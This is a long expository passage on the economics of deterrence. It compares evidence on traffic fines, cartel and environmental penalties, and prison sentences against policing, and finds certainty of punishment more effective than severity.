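Norway raised its fixed penalties for traffic offences several times around the turn of the century. According to Elvik and Christensen (2004), the higher penalties do not appear to have improved compliance with speed limits except where there were speed cameras. Elvik's *Increased penalties make people use the seat belt*, which almost certainly describes the same study, reports that automatic counting stations on ordinary roads recorded a higher percentage of drivers breaking the limit in 2003 than in 1995, and that the higher penalties had no effect on this percentage. At camera sites the percentage tended to fall. Elvik attributed the difference to the risk of being caught.

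The risk of being caught is tiny on most roads. Elvik (2024), in *Risk of apprehension for traffic law violations*, estimates that for offences such as speeding, drink-driving and using a phone at the wheel, Norwegian drivers are caught between 1 and 60 times per million kilometres driven while offending. A driver who covers 100 kilometres at 100 km/h instead of 90 saves almost 7 minutes, worth about €1.10 if they value their time at €10 an hour. With a fine of €200, the expected fine for the trip is €1.20 at the top of Elvik's range and 2 cents at the bottom. At the bottom of the range, doubling the fine adds 2 cents to the expected fine, and the fine would have to exceed €11,000 to outweigh the time saved.

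A fixed camera checks every car that passes, so a driver who exceeds the speed limit by more than the camera's tolerance is almost sure to get a ticket. This makes cameras very useful for measuring the effect of the fine alone. It also removes the response on which the inspection game depends. Officers who stop finding speeders on a road have a reason to go elsewhere, but a fixed camera, like the rain in Tsebelis's comparison with police, does not respond to what drivers do.

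Evidence from fixed cameras bears on the classical model, in which the inspection rate does not respond to the fine. If speeding at cameras falls after the fine rises, that supports Becker's prediction. Tsebelis could accept the same result, because his argument is about inspectors who adjust. Over several years the authorities can still change the number of cameras or the tolerance for speeding, so camera enforcement is constant only for a while.

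With some cameras, enforcement can change even in the short run. The German police used mobile cameras for a few hours at a time and chose where and when to set them up, so the number of sessions could fall by a quarter.

The Norwegian results fit both models. The higher penalties failed on roads where officers could cut back on patrols and seemed to work where machines did the checking, as the inspection game predicts. The classical model can also explain the failure, because the chance of a ticket on those roads was so low that even a doubled fine had an expected cost of almost nothing. Patrol records from the ordinary roads before and after each increase could distinguish the two explanations.

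Seat belts fit the inspection game less well. Elvik and Christensen found that belt use rose with the penalty for not wearing one, even though officers generally have to check belts by eye and could have stopped checking once more people wore them. But wearing a belt takes almost no effort, so even a tiny change in the expected fine, or a reminder of the rule, might be enough to persuade drivers to wear one. The result is also only an association, and belt use may have risen for other reasons.

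### Responses to a fine that drivers have not yet paid

Criminologists call the effect of a threatened punishment general deterrence and the effect of having been punished specific deterrence. A comparison of speeding before and after a rise in fines mixes the two, since some drivers have only heard about the new fine and others have paid it.

In Queensland, Australia, speeding and red-light running began to fall after the state announced heavier penalties but before they took effect in July 2022. Nobody had yet paid a higher fine, so drivers must have been reacting to the threat or to the publicity around it.

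Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2004), in *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines*, found that red-light violations in Israel and San Francisco fell sharply when the fine rose. Young drivers and drivers of older cars responded most. People convicted of violent or property crimes ran more red lights on average, but they responded to the fine as strongly as other drivers. This supports Becker's assumption that criminals respond to incentives much as other people do. The fall in violations would count against the inspection game only if the police had been free to reduce enforcement and drivers had had time to notice the reduction.

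Another way to isolate the effect of the threat is to look at jumps in the schedule of fines. In Germany, a driver going 25 km/h over the limit pays less than one going 26 over. If drivers know this and care, some who would otherwise go slightly faster will keep to 25 over, and recorded speeds will cluster there, which economists call bunching. All drivers on the road face the same chance of meeting a camera, so only the penalty changes at the cutoff. At the 25 km/h cutoff, the penalty points also rise from one to three, and a second such offence within a year brings a driving ban, while at the 30 km/h cutoff only the fine rises.

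The German schedule produced modest bunching. Traxler and colleagues used about 155,000 tickets to compare the number at each cutoff with the number predicted by a smooth curve through the other speeds. They found 36 per cent more tickets than expected at the 25 km/h cutoff and 42 per cent more at 30, both statistically significant. The estimate at 20 was too imprecise to interpret, and there was no excess at 40, 50 or 60. Drivers who go that fast may enjoy it too much to care about the fine, or may expect to get away with it. They also face a driving ban, which makes the extra money less important.

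The 2009 reform nearly doubled the jump in the fine at 20 km/h over the limit, from €33.50 to €63.50. Among tickets close to that cutoff, the share on the cheaper side then rose by about 5 percentage points. The jump at 25 km/h over stayed at €10, and the excess of tickets there fell from 39 to 26 per cent above the expected number. Some drivers who used to settle at 25 over may have slowed to 20 to avoid the larger jump. A general trend towards slower driving explains these shifts less easily than the overall fall in speeding, because they happened at particular speeds.

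A Finnish schedule with far larger jumps produced no bunching. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, studied camera tickets from April 2018 to May 2020. In Finland the fine for driving up to 20 km/h over the limit is fixed at €140 to €200. Above that, police set the fine in day-fines, each worth one-sixtieth of the driver's net monthly income above €255, minus €3 for each dependant. A driver just over the cutoff usually receives 10 to 12 day-fines. With 10, someone without children who takes home €4,062 a month pays about €635 instead of €200. In 2019 the police fined the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen €120,680 under this system.

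Where the limit is 100 km/h, slowing from 121 to 120 avoids the jump in the fine and adds two and a half seconds to a 10-kilometre drive. Yet the distribution of speeds was smooth at the cutoff, even among the quarter of ticketed drivers with the highest incomes. It was also smooth in data from roadside stations, which measure all traffic, not only speeders. At one site with both a station and a camera, speeds clustered tightly around the speed limit but not just below the cutoff.

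Kaila suggests that the difference is how easily drivers can understand the schedule. The German fines are the same for everybody, and most surveyed drivers could say where the fines jumped, even if they were out of date on the amounts. A Finnish driver has to know the cutoff, the police's deduction for measurement error and a formula that depends on income.

Finnish fines may still deter speeding even though drivers don't bunch at the cutoff. Kaila proposes that drivers replace the complicated schedule with a rule of thumb, in which the fine rises steadily with speed. A driver who thinks this way may slow down a good deal because fines are high, but has no reason to slow to exactly 20 km/h over the limit. Bunching measures whether people respond to the details of a schedule, so it doesn't capture a driver who slows from 25 km/h over to 12 because speeding has become expensive.

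### Responses to a fine that drivers have paid

In Becker's model, a past fine is a sunk cost. Drivers who already know the chance of being caught and the size of the fine learn nothing from a ticket, so they should drive as before. Evidence from cameras clearly contradicts this prediction.

*Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses data from speed cameras in Říčany, a town outside Prague, which recorded every passage of more than a million cars over several years. The cameras trigger a ticket only for cars at least about 14 km/h over the limit, and drivers do not know this threshold. Cars just above and just below it are therefore very similar, except that only the owners of the faster ones get a ticket. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the ticket, a method called a regression discontinuity design. The cameras work automatically, so enforcement stays constant.

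A ticket of about $40 cut the share of trips above the speed limit from 30 to 20 per cent and the chance of another ticket by 70 per cent. Ticketed drivers passed through the town as often as before, but more slowly. The effect was immediate and lasted at least two years. Cars travelling behind a ticketed car also slowed down, partly because the car in front held them up.

The size of the fine made much less difference. The fine jumps from $40 to $85 at a second, higher speed threshold, and drivers caught just above it drove afterwards much like those caught just below it. Dušek and Traxler found no statistically significant extra effect of the larger fine on average, but they did find one for trips in conditions that favour speeding. That exception matters because those trips include the most dangerous driving.

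Ticketed drivers who slowed down mostly dropped to slightly below the speed limit, rather than to just below the enforcement threshold. Dušek and Traxler infer that drivers learn from a ticket that the limit is enforced, but not exactly where the tolerance ends. Drivers who complied only after a second ticket were an exception, slowing a little after the first and further after the second.

The size of the fine had a clearer effect in the Finnish data. Because drivers do not bunch at the cutoff for income-based fines, Kaila could compare drivers just above it, whose fines were about €200 higher on average, with those just below it. The table gives the share of drivers just below the cutoff who committed another traffic offence, and the difference the larger fine made, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

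| Months since the ticket | Reoffended after the smaller fine | Effect of the larger fine, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8% | −1.7 | −3.3 to −0.1 |
| 6 | 13.7% | −2.1 | −3.9 to −0.3 |
| 9 | 19.2% | −2.8 | −5.0 to −0.6 |
| 12 | 24.2% | −1.1 | −3.6 to +1.4 |

After six months, the larger fine had reduced reoffending by about 15 per cent. Kaila interprets the last row as a sign that the effect wears off within a year. The data are compatible with that, but the range at 12 months includes the estimate for 9 months, so the fading is less certain than the initial effect.

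The Czech and Finnish results are more consistent than they first seem. The extra fine in Říčany was about $45 and had no visible effect. The lowest-income quarter of Finnish drivers faced an increase of only about €50 at the cutoff, which also had no visible effect. For the highest-income quarter, the fine rose by about €500, and reoffending within six months fell by 4.5 percentage points, although the estimates for separate income groups are imprecise. At a lower cutoff, where everyone's fine rises by the same small amount, high and low earners responded similarly. This suggests that the income groups responded differently because of the size of the increase, not the kind of person paying it.

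Low-income drivers who crossed into the same income-based system paid little more and drove as before. This answers the possible objection that drivers respond to an income-based fine because it feels more serious than a fixed one, regardless of the amount.

A large fine can also change drivers' behaviour without teaching them anything, because someone who has just lost €500 may drive less for a few months to save money on petrol. Dušek and Traxler could rule this out because their cameras also recorded legal trips, and the number of trips did not change. Kaila observes only new offences, so part of the Finnish effect could come from less driving.

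Florida patrol officers sometimes record a lower speed than they measured, which spares the driver a higher fine. Kaila used only camera tickets because of such practices. The economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello studied the Florida practice and, as Dušek and Traxler report, found that drivers whose fines were reduced reoffended more and had a higher risk of accidents. This is evidence that higher fines deter drivers on roads policed by officers, though it concerns only drivers already caught and doesn't show the effect of the number of patrols.

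How quickly a ticket arrives seems to matter little for later speeding. In a separate study, Dušek and Traxler again found a strong and lasting fall in speeding after a ticket, but no robust difference between drivers whose tickets came quickly and those whose tickets came late.

If drivers learn about enforcement mainly from their own tickets, they will be slow to notice that patrols have become rarer. In Říčany, a single ticket still affected driving two years later. Police could therefore cut patrols after fines rise and see little increase in speeding for some time. This may be one reason German motorways had both fewer camera sessions and fewer speeders.

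The same evidence counts against taking Becker's advice too far in traffic enforcement. Replacing two $40 tickets with one $85 ticket keeps the average payment about the same, but in Říčany receiving a ticket changed drivers' behaviour far more than doubling the fine did. A city that raised fines and halved its inspections would give up half of its tickets, and their effect on drivers, for a gain that Dušek and Traxler could detect only in certain driving conditions.

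Kaila also calculated how large a flat fine would have to be to replace the Finnish system without increasing reoffending at the cutoff. The fine would have to jump by €215 at the cutoff for everybody, close to the present average of €204. For the lowest-income quarter the jump would rise from €52 to €215, and the total fine would take about 40 per cent of a month's net income instead of 25 per cent. For the highest-income quarter the jump would fall from €499 to €215. Becker's uniform fine for the same harm could therefore achieve about the same compliance as Bentham's fines in proportion to wealth, but poorer drivers would pay a much larger share of the total.

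## Large fines on companies

The largest fines fall on companies. A company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate the chance of detection, so it should resemble the calculating offender in both models more closely than a driver does.

Tsebelis (1991), in *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries*, applied his argument to regulated firms and concluded that the size of the fine has no effect on them "under a wide range of conditions". He made the same claim about the strictness of the rule. Suppose a firm saves 5 by ignoring a strict standard and 3 by ignoring a looser one, and the fine is 25. Loosening the standard cuts the inspection rate from 20 to 12 per cent, but half the firms still break the rule.

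His result depends on the agency noticing when an industry starts to comply and then turning to other work. Traffic police get that feedback within hours. A competition authority may decide only a handful of price-fixing cases a year, and a drop in cases could mean that firms have stopped fixing prices or that they hide it better. Some agencies also cannot cut inspections below a minimum set by law.

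### The fine that would stop a cartel

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Suppose a cartel lets one member overcharge by 10 per cent on sales of 100 million euros a year. Over five years the firm gains 50 million. If the authorities catch 15 per cent of cartels, the fine has to be 50/0.15, or about 333 million, to cancel the expected gain.

The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, calculates fines differently. Under its 2006 guidelines, it takes up to 30 per cent of the yearly sales affected, multiplies by the number of years the firm took part, and adds 15 to 25 per cent of one year's sales for joining the cartel at all. The firm in the example would owe 90 million at a rate of 15 per cent with the smallest extra charge, and 175 million at the highest rates.

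EU law also caps the fine at 10 per cent of the company's total turnover in the previous business year. If the firm sells only this product, it can be fined at most 10 million, so it would make a net gain of 40 million even if the Commission caught every cartel. If the cap were doubled, it would still gain 30 million. The firm would need a turnover of 3.3 billion before the cap allowed a fine of 333 million. The cap therefore protects specialised firms most, and does little for a conglomerate that fixes the price of one product among many.

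Customers can also sue for their losses. If they recovered the whole 50 million, the specialised firm would owe 60 million if caught, and the authorities would need to catch 83 per cent of cartels to deter the firm.

### How many cartels the authorities catch

Nobody knows how many cartels go undiscovered, so the 15 per cent is a guess. The best-known estimates instead measure the chance that a cartel is detected in any one year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, put this at about 13 per cent for the Commission, and Bryant and Eckard (1991) put it at no more than 13 to 17 per cent in the United States.

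Both estimates of the yearly chance of detection are based on how long the convicted cartels had lasted. If cartels run for seven and a half years on average before detection, for example, the yearly chance is about 13 per cent. But the sample leaves out cartels that the authorities never found, which are presumably better hidden, so the chance for all cartels is probably lower.

The difference greatly affects the size of the fine needed. Each year in the cartel, the firm gains 10 million and risks being fined. If detection ends the cartel, the fine that cancels the gain is 10 million divided by the yearly risk of being fined.

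| Yearly chance of detection | Chance of detection within five years | Fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | €333 million |
| 6% | 27% | €167 million |
| 13% | 50% | €77 million |
| 17% | 61% | €59 million |

A fine of 90 million would be more than enough to deter a cartel at the published European detection rate, but only about a quarter of what is needed at a rate of 3 per cent. Writers who quote 13 per cent as the share of all cartels that authorities catch will conclude that fines must be several times larger than the estimate implies.

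Economists have similarly disagreed about whether the Commission's actual fines are large enough to deter cartels. In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Monnier and Combe (2011) compared the fines in 64 decisions from 1975 to 2009 with the firms' estimated gains. They judged the fines moderate overall, whatever the probability of detection, and called overenforcement a myth. In a 2011 paper subtitled *The Myth of Underdeterrence*, Marie-Laure Allain, Marcel Boyer and colleagues argued that many of the Commission's fines were already large enough. They reasoned that members keep deciding whether to stay in a cartel, which lowers the fine needed to deter them.

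Both sides also have to estimate what prices would have been without the cartel. If the true overcharge in the example were 5 per cent instead of 10, every fine in the table would halve. The dispute is unlikely to end soon because it depends on two numbers that nobody can observe. It is easier to say that the cap is too low for specialised firms than to say whether fines in general are too low.

### Immunity for the first to confess

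Competition authorities also rely on cartel members to report each other. Under a leniency programme, the first company to come forward with evidence pays no fine. In the EU, companies that come forward later can have their fines cut by at most half.

Suppose the firm in the example expects one more year of cartel profits, worth 10 million. If it confesses now, it gives up that money and pays no fine. If it stays silent, there is a 13 per cent risk that the authorities will discover the cartel on their own. If the firm also sees a 10 per cent chance that a partner will confess first, the total risk of a fine rises to about 22 per cent.

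| Fine | Expected fine if the firm trusts its partners | Expected fine if it suspects them | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €1.3 million | €2.2 million | Stays silent |
| €50 million | €6.5 million | €10.9 million | Confesses only if it suspects them |
| €100 million | €13 million | €21.7 million | Confesses |

Immunity is worth almost nothing to a firm facing a small fine. If the fine is 50 million, a slight suspicion is enough to make the firm confess, and its cartel partners, knowing this, have a reason to confess first. The specialised firm whose fine cannot exceed 10 million gains little by confessing, so the cap weakens the leniency programme as well as direct deterrence.

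In the inspection game, a heavier fine lets the inspector check less. Leniency reverses this link between fines and detection, because a heavier fine makes offenders more willing to supply evidence, and the authority does not have to pay for more inspections. Tsebelis mentioned a similar arrangement in 1989 when discussing how the US Congress supervises the executive. Congress can monitor agencies itself, like a police patrol, or wait for citizens to complain, like a fire brigade waiting for an alarm. He suggested adding alarms to his game as a third option for the enforcer, which would have been a natural way to model leniency.

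The authority could still respond as he predicted, by cutting its own investigations once confessions start coming in. That would weaken the programme, because a firm that trusts its partners confesses only if it fears that outsiders will discover the cartel. Confessions can also come from cartels that are collapsing anyway. A firm in such a cartel has no future profits to lose, so it will confess whatever the size of the fine, and the cartel would have ended without its confession.

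The number of confessions is therefore a poor measure of success. The economist Nathan Miller instead studied how the number of cartels discovered in the United States changed after the government strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. Discoveries rose at first and then fell below their earlier level. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, but the later fall could also have happened because the government did fewer investigations of its own.

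### One paper mill's fine and its neighbours

Leniency does not help against an offence that a company commits alone, such as polluting a river. But large American paper mills must report their own discharges every month, which gives regulators another source of information. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses these reports to follow 217 mills. Its data from 1988 to 1996 contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

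The regulators already knew about most violations without an inspection, so the mills' main uncertainty was whether they would be punished. When a regulator fined one mill, the others it oversaw learned that it was willing to punish violations. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation across the state fell by about two-thirds, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In the second year, the reduction was 27 per cent.

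Fines usually follow violations, so the drop might only be a return to normal after a bad spell. This is less likely because bad spells in the data lasted no more than about three months, while on average more than five months passed between a violation and its fine. However, the estimate rests on only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 regulators.

Whether there was a fine mattered much more than how large it was. A fine 1 per cent larger was associated with 0.11 per cent fewer violations, so doubling it would cut them by about 7 per cent. Even this estimate comes mostly from comparing years with a fine to years without one, since the analysis treats no fine as a fine of zero. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

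These mills are a poor test of payoff irrelevance because regulators had little room to inspect less when the mills complied. The law required at least one inspection a year for each large mill, and the average was 1.1. A rise in the legal maximum penalty would be a better test. Shimshack and Ward cite a study by Sarah Stafford in which violations of hazardous waste rules fell after the maximum penalty went up. But Stafford had no data on enforcement, so she could not test whether inspectors later cut back.

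Financial regulation shows a similar pattern to the paper mills. Dilmé and Garrett cite several studies in which companies reported their finances less aggressively after the US Securities and Exchange Commission acted against others in their industry. In workplace safety, a review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or penalty. The possibility of an inspection alone had less effect.

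### What the reviews of corporate crime found

Across all kinds of corporate crime, the evidence that punishment deters looks weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) collected studies of how laws, inspections and penalties affect offences that employees commit on a company's behalf. It calculated 25 average effects for different combinations of policy and study type. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

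Earlier research found no consistent effect of punitive sanctions, but treatments that combined several kinds of intervention did better. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up with 80 effect estimates from 58 studies, reached the same conclusion and recommended that agencies mix their methods.

The contrast between punitive sanctions and combined interventions is less sharp than it sounds. Ten comparisons between companies gave an average correlation of 0.08 between punitive sanctions and compliance, with a 95 per cent range from −0.02 to 0.18. Six comparisons for combined interventions gave 0.11, with a range from 0.01 to 0.22. Both correlations are small and their ranges mostly overlap. Only the second is statistically significant, because its range narrowly excludes zero.

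Simple comparisons of this kind can also hide deterrence, because regulators punish the worst companies most. In Shimshack and Ward's basic analysis, paper mills that had received formal warnings broke the rules more often afterwards. This pattern disappeared once they allowed for some mills being persistently worse than others. The reviews have a bias in the other direction, because studies with weaker methods tended to find more deterrence. Simpson and colleagues asked for better studies before anyone draws firm conclusions. The reviews' averages also combine fines with other punishments, so they cannot show what happens when a fine doubles.

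### Who bears the fine

A fine for past conduct falls mostly on shareholders, because most of the money would otherwise have gone to them. The company can't recover it by raising prices, since any price that would bring in more profit after the fine would also have done so before. But the shareholders who bear the fine may have bought their shares long after the offence, and those who profited from the offence may have sold theirs.

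But a fine that is too small to break up a cartel can raise its prices. The Commission bases its fines on sales, so they act like a tax on an active cartel's revenue. If a unit costs 6 to make and the cartel expects to lose a tenth of its revenue in fines, it sets its price as if the unit cost 6.67. Customers then pay part of the fine in advance through higher prices. The economists Vasiliki Bageri, Yannis Katsoulacos and Giancarlo Spagnolo pointed out in 2013 that fines based on sales can have this effect on prices.

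Workers can also lose their jobs when companies are fined heavily. Watson (2025) linked surprise inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to confidential census records on individual plants. Plants that received high fines cut employment and became more likely to close, while plants that received low fines added workers and became less likely to close. Lowering the high fines might not have saved those jobs, however. Watson argues that fines are low where safety improvements are profitable for the plant and high where they mainly benefit others. Plants with high fines may therefore have shrunk because the required improvements were expensive, rather than because of the fine.

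The managers who decided to break the law may pay nothing. Suppose a sales director joins a cartel, collects larger bonuses for five years and retires before the authorities find out. The company's 333 million euro fine does not threaten her. Companies can try to deter their employees by reclaiming bonuses or dismissing people, but they cannot take more than an employee has. Simpson and colleagues note that employees who break the law for their company may gain indirectly through promotion or bonuses. A fine on the company does not remove those gains unless the company acts.

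Prison is one way to reach managers directly. In the United States, individuals who fix prices face up to ten years, while the European Commission can fine only the companies. Under American water pollution law, the company pays the fines for excess discharges that Shimshack and Ward studied, but employees who deliberately falsify the monthly reports face criminal penalties, including jail. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported lower discharges when no inspector was present. Their test would have missed false reports from a mill that cut its discharges whenever an inspector arrived.

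## Certainty against severity of punishment

For robbery, burglary and other serious crimes, a heavier punishment usually means more time in prison. Two difficulties make its effect hard to measure.

Crime affects punishment as well as the other way round. Cities with a lot of crime hire more police, and legislators pass tougher laws when crime is rising, so a simple comparison can make police and prisons look like causes of crime. The bias can also make long sentences look like a better deterrent than they are. If a crime wave overloads the courts, prosecutors may settle for lighter sentences, and short sentences will then coincide with high crime even if long ones deter nobody.

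Prison also reduces crime by confining offenders, which criminologists call incapacitation. Suppose a burglar breaks into ten houses a year when free, and the police always catch him after two years of freedom. With a two-year sentence he is free half the time and averages five burglaries a year. With a four-year sentence he is free a third of the time and averages 3.3. His burglaries fall by a third even though the longer sentence does not deter him.

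One way to separate the effects of confinement and deterrence is to look at when crime falls. The burglar's extra confinement begins only when his old sentence would have ended, so it cannot explain any fall in burglary during the first two years. In 1999 the economists Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt applied this reasoning to a Californian law that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders, and found that some crime rates fell by 4 per cent soon after the change. The criminologists Anthony Doob and Cheryl Webster later objected that the study used only odd-numbered years and did not explain why.

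### Three comparisons between people

A stronger method is to compare people who live under the same police at the same time but face different sentences.

California's three-strikes law of 1994 created such a difference. Until voters narrowed the law in 2012, anyone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies, known as strikes, faced 25 years to life for a further felony, even a minor one. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, studied prisoners released in 1994 whom the state had tried twice for serious or violent felonies. 974 of them had two strikes, while 473 had only one because a court had convicted them of a lesser offence the other time. If the lesser conviction depended on luck, such as a good witness or a lenient judge, the groups differed only in the sentence they now risked.

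People with two strikes had about 15 per cent fewer arrests a year. In Illinois and New York, which had no three-strikes law, the same comparison showed no difference. The threatened sentence had roughly quadrupled, from 64 months to 22 years, so the elasticity of arrests with respect to sentence length is only about 0.12.

Even that may be too high. In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2017) reanalysed the data and found that people with two strikes had averaged 7.6 earlier arrests and the others 8.5, so the two groups were not quite alike. The gap in later arrests also came almost entirely from drug offences, where people with two strikes had 31 per cent fewer. For the main violent and property crimes, the difference was 0.3 per cent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The law may therefore have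 deterred no serious crime, though the data are also consistent with a moderate effect.

An Italian pardon produced much stronger evidence of deterrence. In August 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners who had less than three years left to serve. Any of them who committed another crime within five years, and received more than two years for it, would also have to serve the rest of the old sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, depending on when they had entered prison.

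Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, followed 20,950 of these former inmates for seven months, during which 11.5 per cent returned to prison. Each extra month of suspended sentence cut the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. They estimated the elasticity at 0.74 over seven months and at about 0.45 over a year.

But a person with more time left to serve has also served less, and Drago and colleagues assumed that time served has no effect on later offending. If prison makes people more likely to offend, those who left earlier would offend less even without deterrence. Roodman calculates that an elasticity of 0.48 between time served and later crime would then fit the data. His best guess is still that deterrence explains much of the result. He also notes that the threat was unusually personal, because these people knew a new conviction could bring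 back their suspended sentence. A law that lengthens sentences for a whole class of crimes doesn't give anyone such a clear warning.

In Florida, juvenile courts handle offences committed before the offender's 18th birthday, and adult courts handle later ones. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, estimate that this makes the expected sentence about 230 per cent longer at that birthday. They followed 64,073 people with at least one arrest before the age of 17, and looked for a sudden drop in arrests for serious crimes at 18.

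Lee and McCrary found almost no deterrent effect. The odds of arrest fell by 1.8 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a fall of more than 11 per cent. Even an 11 per cent fall would imply an elasticity below 0.05. They also used a model of offenders' choices to estimate the effect of lengthening sentences generally, and the highest elasticity consistent with their data was 0.13.

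Police might have hidden a real deterrent effect by letting 17-year-olds off more often than 18-year-olds. This is unlikely, because the analysis covers only crimes such as robbery and burglary, and everyone in it already had an arrest record. Confinement did have a visible effect. Among those arrested just before turning 18, about 20 per cent were arrested again within 30 days, compared with about 10 per cent of those arrested just after.

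Very long sentences may also increase homicide. Marvell and Moody (2001) compared American states over time and found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run. Their explanation, which Bentham had given for burglars, is that a criminal who already faces the heaviest penalty has a motive to kill witnesses. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, people with two strikes had more than five times as many murder arrests, but the number of cases was tiny.

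The size of the homicide estimate is hard to believe, because a law that a state rarely applies gives few criminals a reason to kill. Marvell and Moody report an increase in homicides in almost all of the 24 states with three-strikes laws, yet according to figures that Roodman cites, only Georgia used its law nearly as often as California did.

### Patience

A longer prison sentence adds punishment only at the end. Economists measure patience with a discount factor. For someone with a yearly factor of 0.8, a year in prison that starts a year from now is 80 per cent as bad as one that starts today, one that starts in two years is 64 per cent as bad, and so on. The table adds up these weights to express each sentence in years of immediate imprisonment.

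| Yearly discount factor | Five-year sentence | Ten-year sentence | Increase that the offender feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3% |

Doubling a prison sentence doubles the threat only for someone who cares as much about the distant future as about the present. Lee and McCrary (2005) make the same point in *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, an early version of the Florida study.

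The interpretation of the Californian elasticity also depends on how patient offenders are. If people with two strikes had an annual discount factor of 0.8, a 22-year term would feel only 43 per cent worse than a 64-month one. The 15 per cent fall in their arrests would then imply an elasticity of almost 0.5 with respect to the punishment they felt, four times the elasticity with respect to sentence length.

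A fine is usually due within weeks, so doubling it doubles the threat for patient and impatient people alike. The weak effects of long prison terms are therefore poor evidence that large fines fail to deter. Impatience also gives certainty an advantage over severity, which Becker could explain only by assuming that offenders like risk. A higher chance of detection makes arrest, a night in a cell and a lawyer's bill more likely, and these all come quickly.

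Impatience probably doesn't fully explain the Florida findings. Lee and McCrary put the average time in custody at 63 days for juveniles and 207 days for adults. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, their model predicts that the odds of arrest should drop by about 94 per cent at 18. They conclude that young offenders have very short horizons. But even someone who cares about next year only a hundredth as much as about today would find 207 days more than one and a half times as bad as 63. Some teenagers may not have known how much the penalty rose, or may not have thought about it, although Lee and McCrary expect people with an arrest record to know how the two courts differ.

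### More police

Some of the best evidence on policing comes from terrorist attacks and alerts, because governments then move officers for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on the guarded blocks, with no appreciable change further away. In Washington, Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that about 50 per cent more police on days of high terror alert cut crime by about 15 per cent, an elasticity of 0.3. Mirko Draca, Stephen Machin and Robert Witt studied the extra officers sent to central London after the bombings of July 2005 and estimated an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4.

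Studies of ordinary changes in police numbers give similar results. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary compared American cities over several decades, correcting for errors in the counts of officers, and found that a 10 percent increase in police went with about 3.4 percent less violent crime and 1.7 percent less property crime.

These elasticities are with respect to police numbers, which are not quite the same as certainty. According to the figures Lee and McCrary use, victims report about 42 per cent of serious crimes in the United States and the police solve about 20 per cent of those, so an offender's chance of arrest is about 8 per cent. If 10 per cent more officers raised that chance by only 5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to police would be 0.6 with respect to certainty. On the other hand, an officer outside a building prevents theft there mostly by making it impossible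 to get away with, which may do little to deter thieves in the next street, as the Buenos Aires result suggests.

Long sentences still look expensive compared with police spending. Roodman, reworking a comparison by Helland and Tabarrok, estimates that California spent about $300 million a year on the extra prison time of people serving the maximum three-strikes sentence. The same money would have raised police spending by 1.9 per cent, which at an elasticity of 0.35 would have prevented about 19,000 crimes a year. The calculation leaves out the crimes that these prisoners would have committed if free, so it compares the two policies only as deterrents.

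Judges can also make punishment more certain for people already under supervision. In Hawaii, Judge Steven Alm began jailing people on probation immediately but briefly whenever they failed or missed a drug test. The programme, known as HOPE, did very well in a randomised trial, but trials of similar programmes elsewhere, which Roodman also reviews, were disappointing.

| Trial | Follow-up | Arrested, ordinary probation | Arrested, swift and certain jail |
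|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 12 months | 47% | 21% |
| Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas | 650 days | 44% | 40% |
| Delaware | 18 months | 56% | 53% |

Nobody has settled why the mainland programmes failed to repeat Hawaii's success. Alm blames departures from his model, while Mark Kleiman, who evaluated the Hawaiian trial, blames a rigid design that ignored local conditions. The mainland programmes did punish most violations quickly, so certainty alone cannot explain the success in Hawaii. Certain punishment is also easier to achieve in probation, because a drug test detects a violation at once and the authorities know whom to arrest, whereas burglars are much harder to find.

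Certainty of punishment also has to last if it is to keep deterring people. In 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level above a set limit. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell sharply, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being tested, and that they gradually learned how low it was. In 1970 the police carried out one breath test for every 2 million miles driven.

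Reviewers of this literature mostly find stronger evidence that certainty deters crime than that severity does. Doob and Webster concluded in 2003 that "sentence severity has no effect on the level of crime." In a more careful 2013 review, Daniel Nagin found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost, and much better evidence that the certainty of being caught deters. He distinguished this from the certainty of going to prison once caught. Chalfin and McCrary found in 2017 that there was considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to severity. Roodman, also in 2017, concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter, and that at current American levels of imprisonment, the crimes prison prevents by confining people are roughly offset by those it causes after their release.

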